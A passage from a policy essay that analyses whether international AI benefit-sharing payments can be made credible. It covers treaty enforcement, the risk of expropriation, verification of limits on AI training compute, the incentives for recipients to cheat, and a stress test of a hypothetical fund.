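A treaty turns a promise into a legal obligation, but a determined government can still escape it. In the United States, Congress can override a treaty at home by passing a later law, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress. Winning a legal claim doesn't guarantee payment. Starting in 2003, Russia broke up the oil company Yukos, largely through enormous tax demands. Its former majority shareholders sued under an energy treaty, and in 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded them $50 billion. Russia has refused to pay, and the shareholders have spent years trying to seize its property in other countries. A treaty claim is therefore worth most when the debtor has valuable assets in countries whose courts will enforce it.

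Data centres could serve this purpose. Bostrom suggests that an AI company spread its data centres and intellectual property, such as model weights, across several countries. If the United States expropriated foreign investors, the host countries could respond by seizing the data centres on their territory or using shared shutdown keys to turn off those elsewhere.

Moving weights abroad would do little to discourage a takeover, because the US government could still seize any copy the company kept at home. Data centres abroad are better security, but how much better depends on their share of the company's computing power. If the company doubles its computing power every year, losing a tenth of it would set the company back by less than two months, and losing half by a year. Companies might hesitate to put that much in other countries, whose governments could be tempted to seize the chips for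 their own use. Those governments would also need American suppliers for replacements, so their hold on the company would weaken as the chips aged.

### Whether a decisive lead would make every promise worthless

Penalties for default may fail to deter a state with decisively superior AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that such a state might have weapons that protect it from retaliation and enough wealth to ignore sanctions or a lost deposit. The expectation alone may lead other governments to refuse to make deals with it. Reputation might not restrain it either, since a country that no longer needs partners has less use for their trust. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. They also explain why gestures of goodwill prove little, even when they require real sacrifice. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would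 have even more to gain from such gestures than a peaceful one, because it would want to avoid war until it was ready.

This objection is weaker for promises of money than for promises about security. A country rich enough to ignore the penalty for stopping payment would also barely notice the payments. If AI made the American economy ten times as large, $100 billion a year would be about 0.03% of its output, and the government would save very little by stopping. It might stop anyway, since rich countries already give much less aid than they can afford. But a country that becomes much more powerful is more likely to keep a promise to pay than a promise not to use its new power.

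The objection also matters little for the weakest states. The United States could already break a promise to Malawi with almost no consequences, so Malawi's payments depend on American politics with or without an American lead in AI. China has far more to lose from such a lead because it can now retaliate.

No country is certain to gain decisive superiority. Patell and Guest list three claims a rival might doubt: that AI can give a country decisive superiority, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy other states. A rival that gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the overall risk at one in eight. Modest reassurance might then be enough. The lead could also be short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States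 paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But a small lead might grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research, so a rival can't count on catching up.

#### Bostrom's reply

A different answer, drawn from Bostrom's case for letting people worldwide buy shares in AI companies, relies on powerful people inside the host state. A government needs officials, judges and politicians to carry out an expropriation. If many of them and their supporters own shares, they have a personal reason to defend shareholders' property. Bostrom compares this to multinationals bringing in prominent local families as co-investors when building in countries with unreliable courts. He thinks AI companies will need such allies because they may be enormously profitable, employ few people and attract blame for job losses.

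His argument is weakest when a government can treat foreign owners differently from its own citizens. If foreigners own 40% of a company and the host state cancels their shares, every remaining owner's claim on the profits grows by two-thirds. Americans who would fight nationalisation might welcome this, unless they feared their own shares would be cancelled next or expected other countries to retaliate against American property.

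The sale of TikTok is a milder example. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the app's American business or face a ban, although American investors owned a large part of ByteDance. By early 2026 a joint venture had taken over the business, and ByteDance kept less than a fifth of it. The investors' influence didn't stop the law, but the law required a sale, not a confiscation.

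Yukos is a harsher test of Bostrom's argument. The Russian state destroyed the company even though its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the country's richest man and Western investors also held shares. A share is only worth something if the state enforces the owner's rights. American courts protect owners much better than Russian ones do, but Bostrom's argument would have to hold when AI might give the government far more power over its own elites.

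A benefit-sharing fund could improve its chances of being paid by owning the same class of shares as American pension funds. To stop paying the fund, the US government would then have to either single out its shares openly or act against shareholders in general, which would hurt millions of American savers.

Patell and Guest also consider building AI that would refuse to help attack other countries. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the document that specifies how a model should behave. But nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and foreign governments would struggle to confirm that the United States had no secret models without this restriction. The American government also recently rejected a supplier's limits on how it may use a model, so it seems unlikely to welcome stricter ones.

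### Recipients that take the money and build in secret

A payer also has to trust the recipient. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors. Inspectors watched the frozen site, but in 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium elsewhere. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. North Korea had its own complaint, since some of the oil had come late and the reactors were years behind schedule.

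The lower the limit a state accepts on AI training runs, the more easily it could hide a run that exceeds it. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, and draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's plan, would occupy 100,000 chips for more than nine months and draw 150 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips could finish a run of that size in a month, using about as much electricity as a large office building. The paper proposes looking for hidden chips by tracking sales, monitoring electricity use, carrying out surprise inspections and encouraging whistleblowers.

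Yearly inspections could miss even the larger run if it began the day after the inspectors left. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements based on verification alone become unstable if a short breach could bring a decisive advantage. It favours checking compliance in near real time. Devices built into AI chips might do this, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

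Payments can deter cheating if the recipient has enough to lose. Suppose the middle power could secretly restart its $50 billion programme, and inspectors have a chance p of catching it early, before it has spent much. If they do, it loses the programme and all future payments, worth V today. Cheating is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) × $50 billion > p × V.

| What the recipient would lose | Value today | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
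|---|---|---|
| $575 million a year, 10% yearly risk of stopping | $4 billion | 93% |
| $7 billion a year, 10% yearly risk of stopping | $50 billion | 50% |
| $7 billion a year, 2% yearly risk of stopping | $117 billion | 30% |

The first row is the payment under MacAskill's formula, which would do almost nothing to deter this country. The other rows show that a reliable payer can deter cheating with weaker inspections, because a recipient has more to lose when it believes the money will keep coming. The calculation leaves out other penalties, such as losing access to chips, which would make cheating less attractive.

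An agreement could release the money monthly, once inspectors had checked that month's data on chips and electricity. Payment should depend on things inspectors can measure. Scholefield and colleagues stress that tests of AI models can't currently certify that a model is safe, so tying payment to that judgement would invite disputes. Counting chips is less ambiguous, though the limit on computing power would need regular revision.

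The payer should not get withheld money back, or it would profit from false accusations. The money could go into a holding account while an independent panel investigated, and a recipient cleared by the panel could collect it with interest. Cash for poor families should continue during the investigation, even though this weakens the penalty, because the families are not responsible for any violation. Recipients also need their own auditors, because a payer that owes a share of AI profits can cheat by understating them.

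### A stress test for any scheme

We can test a scheme by estimating what recipients would receive in the year after each of four events: a hostile election, a market crash, a breach and a sudden AI lead. For example, a fund might normally pay $10 billion a year, with $6 billion from an American tax on AI companies and $4 billion from a $100 billion endowment. Half of the endowment is in American AI shares and half is in a mix of other assets outside the United States.

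| Event | What happens | Next year's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile election | Congress repeals the tax | $4 billion |
| Market crash | AI shares fall by half, other assets by 20% and tax revenue by a third | $6.6 billion |
| Breach | Inspectors accuse one recipient of secret training | $10 billion, with the accused government's share in a holding account |
| Sudden AI lead | The host state ends the tax and cancels the fund's AI shares | $2 billion |

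After the hostile election, the fund could keep paying $10 billion a year by spending its capital, which would last about 13 years if it earned 4% a year. A later government might restore the tax in that time. A scheme financed entirely by yearly appropriations would have no capital to draw on.

The crash reduces both sources of income because both depend on AI companies. Moving the whole endowment into other assets would raise that year's payments only from $6.6 billion to $7.2 billion, since most of the loss comes from the tax. A reserve or a tax with a broader base would help more.

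The most important detail about a breach is who decides that it has happened. A scheme fails this part of the test if the payer can make the accusation, judge it and keep the money. It also fails if recipients have no remedy when the payer breaks the rules.

After the sudden AI lead, Malawi would still receive a fifth of its normal payment, having given up almost nothing. The middle power would have lost most of its income and perhaps its chance of catching up. It should sign only if, by the time power shifts, it would already have received most of what its programme was worth, or if it has security guarantees that it expects to survive the shift.
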